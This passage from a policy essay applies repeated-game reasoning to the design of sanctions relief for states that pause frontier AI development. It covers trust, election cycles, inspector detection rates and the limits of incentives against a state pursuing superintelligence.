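Suppose that in each period the state gives up 10 by pausing and then receives relief worth 12. The coalition gains 9 from the pause and loses 5 by granting the relief. If both keep their word, each period leaves the state 2 better off and the coalition 4 better off.

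If the coalition and the state agree on exactly ten periods, the bargain can fail before it starts. In the tenth period, the state pauses first. The coalition then has its 9 and can save 5 by withholding the relief, with no later period for the state to retaliate in. The state expects this, so it won't pause in the tenth period. The coalition therefore has nothing to lose by withholding relief in the ninth, and the state won't pause then either. The same reasoning applies to each earlier period, back to the first.

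The result changes if nobody knows which period will be the last. Let *d* be the chance that the bargain continues for another period. If the coalition pays now, it can expect future gains of

4*d* + 4*d*² + 4*d*³ + … = 4*d*/(1 − *d*).

If it withholds the relief, it saves 5 but the state stops pausing for good. The coalition therefore does better by paying if

4*d*/(1 − *d*) ≥ 5.

Multiplying both sides by 1 − *d* gives 4*d* ≥ 5 − 5*d*, so *d* must be at least 5/9, or about 56%.

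The lack of a completion date, which made relief harder to design, therefore helps to keep the coalition honest.

#### What elections do to the bargain

Suppose each period lasts a four-year presidential term, and the next president has an even chance of continuing the deal. With *d* at 0.5, the coalition's expected future gain is 4 × 0.5/0.5 = 4. It can save 5 by withholding the relief, so it breaks its promise.

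Suppose the two sides split each four-year exchange into 16 equal quarterly ones, and that only a change of president threatens the deal. Just before the handover, the coalition's expected future gain is still 4, but it would save only 5/16, or about 0.3, by withholding that quarter's relief. It now does better by granting the relief, even though the next president is no more likely to continue the deal.

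This depends on the outgoing president caring what happens afterwards. A president who counts only the gains made in office knows exactly when the last period will be, which for Trump is the end of his term in January 2029. The coalition could cover this risk by paying for the last quarter in advance, since it would lose only one small instalment if the state then broke the pause.

#### How much trust the target needs

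Repetition also reduces how much the state has to trust the coalition at the start. In a single exchange, the state risks 10 to receive 12, so it needs to be at least 83% sure that the coalition will deliver. Now suppose that the exchange repeats, that *d* is 0.9, and that the state thinks the coalition will either always deliver or never deliver. If the coalition always delivers, the state can expect a total gain of 2/(1 − 0.9) = 20. If the coalition never delivers, the state loses 10 in the first period and then stops pausing. The state should try the deal if it thinks there is at least a one-in-three chance that the coalition will always deliver.

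The United States could not guarantee, as Iran demanded, that it would never withdraw from the nuclear deal again. These figures suggest that a target can accept much less than a guarantee if it sees some relief before giving up much.

The calculation depends on the state being able to stop complying without further loss. A laboratory that has lost its researchers may not recover easily, so the first steps should leave teams and equipment in place.

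As the pause neared its end, both sides might have less reason to keep their word, because they would soon receive the last benefit of complying. Scher and colleagues imagine the restrictions ending with a globally monitored project to develop AI cautiously. A promised share in that project could give both sides a reason to keep their word until the pause ended.

### Would relief reward defiance?

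If holdouts receive chips or money for stopping, other governments may start frontier programmes to get the same reward. States that joined at the beginning could also resent a latecomer getting a better deal.

New benefits give governments more incentive to start a programme to win concessions than restored trade does, because restored trade only returns what the target had before. The coalition could limit this incentive by giving every member at least the same access to computing as a former holdout, which fits O'Keefe's idea of sharing benefits throughout the membership. A government that started a programme to win concessions would then pay for the programme, endure the embargo, and end up with no better terms than if it had joined peacefully.

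In practice, a powerful holdout would probably still get better terms, because the coalition would need its cooperation more. The objection is therefore partly right about China. The coalition would have to weigh the harm of setting that precedent against the harm of letting China continue.

### Would relief pay for cheating?

A state could accept relief and secretly keep training on the new chips. In the example, it would receive 12 each period without giving up 10.

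Whether this pays depends on the inspectors. Suppose *d* is again 0.9, and that a state caught cheating receives nothing that period or afterwards. Honest compliance is worth 20. If inspectors had a one-in-three chance of catching the state each period, cheating would also be worth 20, because

12 × ⅔ ÷ (1 − 0.9 × ⅔) = 20.

Any higher chance of detection would make honesty the better choice for the state. Inspectors therefore don't have to catch every violation, as long as the state gains nothing from cheating except avoiding what it would lose by pausing.

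The danger from delivered chips also depends on how many the state already has. A shipment of 50,000 H100-equivalents would add less than 3% to the 1.8 million that China holds at home, but it would more than triple the computing power of a state with only 20,000. Delivering chips to China therefore adds proportionally less risk. Small holdouts should receive hosted computing or money instead.

Financial relief is risky because the target government can spend the money on smuggled chips or a domestic chip industry. The coalition could restrict payments to approved purchases, but the government could then move its own money from those purchases to chips. It would be safer to keep the relief small until inspectors had a good understanding of the target's chip supply.

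### Could any relief be worth more than superintelligence?

If a government believed that superintelligence would give it lasting military and economic dominance, a single successful training run could be worth more to it than decades of sanctions relief, and a one-in-three chance of detection would not discourage it.

In the example, the coalition gives up 5 to provide relief that the state values at 12. If it could expand the relief at the same rate, it could give up as much as the 9 it gains from the pause and offer relief worth 21.6 to the state. A state that thought it was giving up 30 each period would still refuse, however much it trusted the promise.

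A coalition that feared human extinction would value the pause far more and could justify a much larger offer. But a country can use only so many chips, and money may not tempt a government that expects to dominate the world economy.

The effect of the coalition's own verified pause on such a government depends on why it is racing. The pause removes the government's main reason to continue if it fears American superintelligence, but makes winning easier if it wants dominance for itself, because its strongest rivals have stopped.

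Scher and colleagues expect governments to support a halt once they understand the danger. A leader who thought superintelligence would probably kill everyone would have little reason to want it. Scher and colleagues keep military force as a last resort for governments that remain unconvinced. Exit terms can win over a government that would accept a pause on fair conditions, but they can't persuade one that still thinks superintelligence is worth almost any risk.
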